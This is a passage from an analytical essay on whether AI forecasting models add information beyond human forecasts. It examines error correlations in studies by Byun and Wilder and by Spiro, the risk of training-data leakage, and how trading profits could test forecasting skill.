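Suppose each event has a 20% chance, so L is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If two people typically misjudge that chance by 10 percentage points, in unrelated ways, their errors will correlate at 0.16 / 0.17, or 0.94. If they typically misjudge it by 20 points, the correlation is still 0.80. Better forecasters will have more strongly correlated errors, because luck accounts for more of their error.

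The 0.963 correlation is also hard to interpret because the human forecasts in Byun and Wilder's ForecastBench data have a mean squared error of 0.514, although answering 50% every time would give 0.25. Forecasters as good as those in ForecastBench's published results could not do so badly. One possible explanation is that some outcomes were coded the wrong way round. That mistake would make good human and AI forecasts look wrong on the same questions, which would inflate the correlation. Until someone explains the 0.514, the 0.963 is weak evidence about whether the models imitate people.

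Byun and Wilder also used forecasts of the results of 43 social science experiments, where the correlation was only 0.216. Adding the AI forecasts to human forecasts that had been corrected for systematic errors reduced the mean squared error from 0.00524 to 0.00510, or about 3%. If that gain held up on new experiments, it would be evidence against the view that the AI only simulates the corrected human forecast. However, the experiments took place between 2016 and 2022, so GPT-5's training data may have included some of the results.

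Instructing the model to reason against the usual view changed the error correlation from 0.216 to −0.338 and reduced the combined error further, to 0.00490, even though the model's own forecasts became less accurate. Error correlations therefore depend on the prompt, though this result doesn't show which forecast the model would have given as its best estimate. In Byun and Wilder's theory, a positive correlation doesn't rule out added information, because someone who knows how the AI's errors relate to the outcome can use anything in its forecast that the human forecast lacks. Negative correlation matters in their theory because it lets people benefit safely when they don't know how good the AI is.

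In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions, which the models forecast without search. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the models act almost like a single forecaster. By the formula above, though, forecasters with unrelated misjudgments of about 22 points could also have errors correlated at 0.77 if each event had a 20% chance.

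Spiro's other figures suggest that luck isn't the whole explanation. The models' errors had a variance of about 0.16, and a correlation of 0.77 means that they shared about 0.125 of it. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.084 on the same questions. That score includes both luck and the crowd's own misjudgments, so luck can account for at most 0.084 for anyone with the crowd's information. At least 0.04 of the shared variance must therefore come from something else. The models may have learned the same mistaken beliefs, or they may all have lacked news that the crowd had read.

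To find out whether those beliefs came from people, Spiro compared average errors in five subject areas. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the human and model errors had a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, for example, both people and models overestimated the chance of events by about 25 points. We would expect this if the models were simulating human belief, but five subject areas are too few to be convincing (p = 0.053), and the technology average for that period comes from 16 questions. If several companies missed their deadlines through bad luck, people and models would both look too optimistic.

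The resemblance disappeared on questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release, where the correlation was −0.28. That figure is just as uncertain because it rests on even fewer questions. Leakage also affects the comparison. Spiro flagged 27% of the 568 questions as possible leaks because all three models were right with extreme confidence. Without those questions, the correlation between models was almost the same, at 0.78, but other leaked answers could remain.

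A better test, from Tiwari and colleagues' formula, is whether the AI's disagreement with people, f − h, correlates with the human error, h − y. Because the outcome, y, doesn't appear in f − h, luck can make the result noisy but can't create a lasting correlation.

### What trading profits would show

Betting on an AI's forecasts can test whether they contain information that market prices lack. If a contract that pays one dollar costs 20 cents and the event has a 25% chance, the buyer gains five cents on average. A lasting profit from such bets would be evidence that the AI does more than simulate the market, because a simulation of the market would give no reason to think the price was wrong.

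But profits are noisy, and traders choose whether to publish them. The payoff on each of these contracts has a standard deviation of about 43 cents, so a trader needs roughly 300 independent bets before the expected profit is twice its standard error. If 1,000 traders each make 300 such bets without a real advantage, about 23 of them will finish that far ahead through luck, and those 23 are the most likely to describe their methods in public.

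A profit may also come from speed. Suppose news raises the chance of an event from 20% to 35%, and a program reads an article about it within seconds and buys at 22 cents. A skilled person who read the same article might reach 35% a few minutes later. A program that quickly simulated that person could make the same profit without forecasting any better than people do.

A more informative test would record every bet in advance and calculate its profit as if it had been placed at the price an hour or a day later, after people had time to read the news. If the bets were still profitable after that delay, across hundreds of independent bets, the profit would be hard to attribute to speed or selective reporting. But the AI could still be simulating someone who reads more than the traders do.
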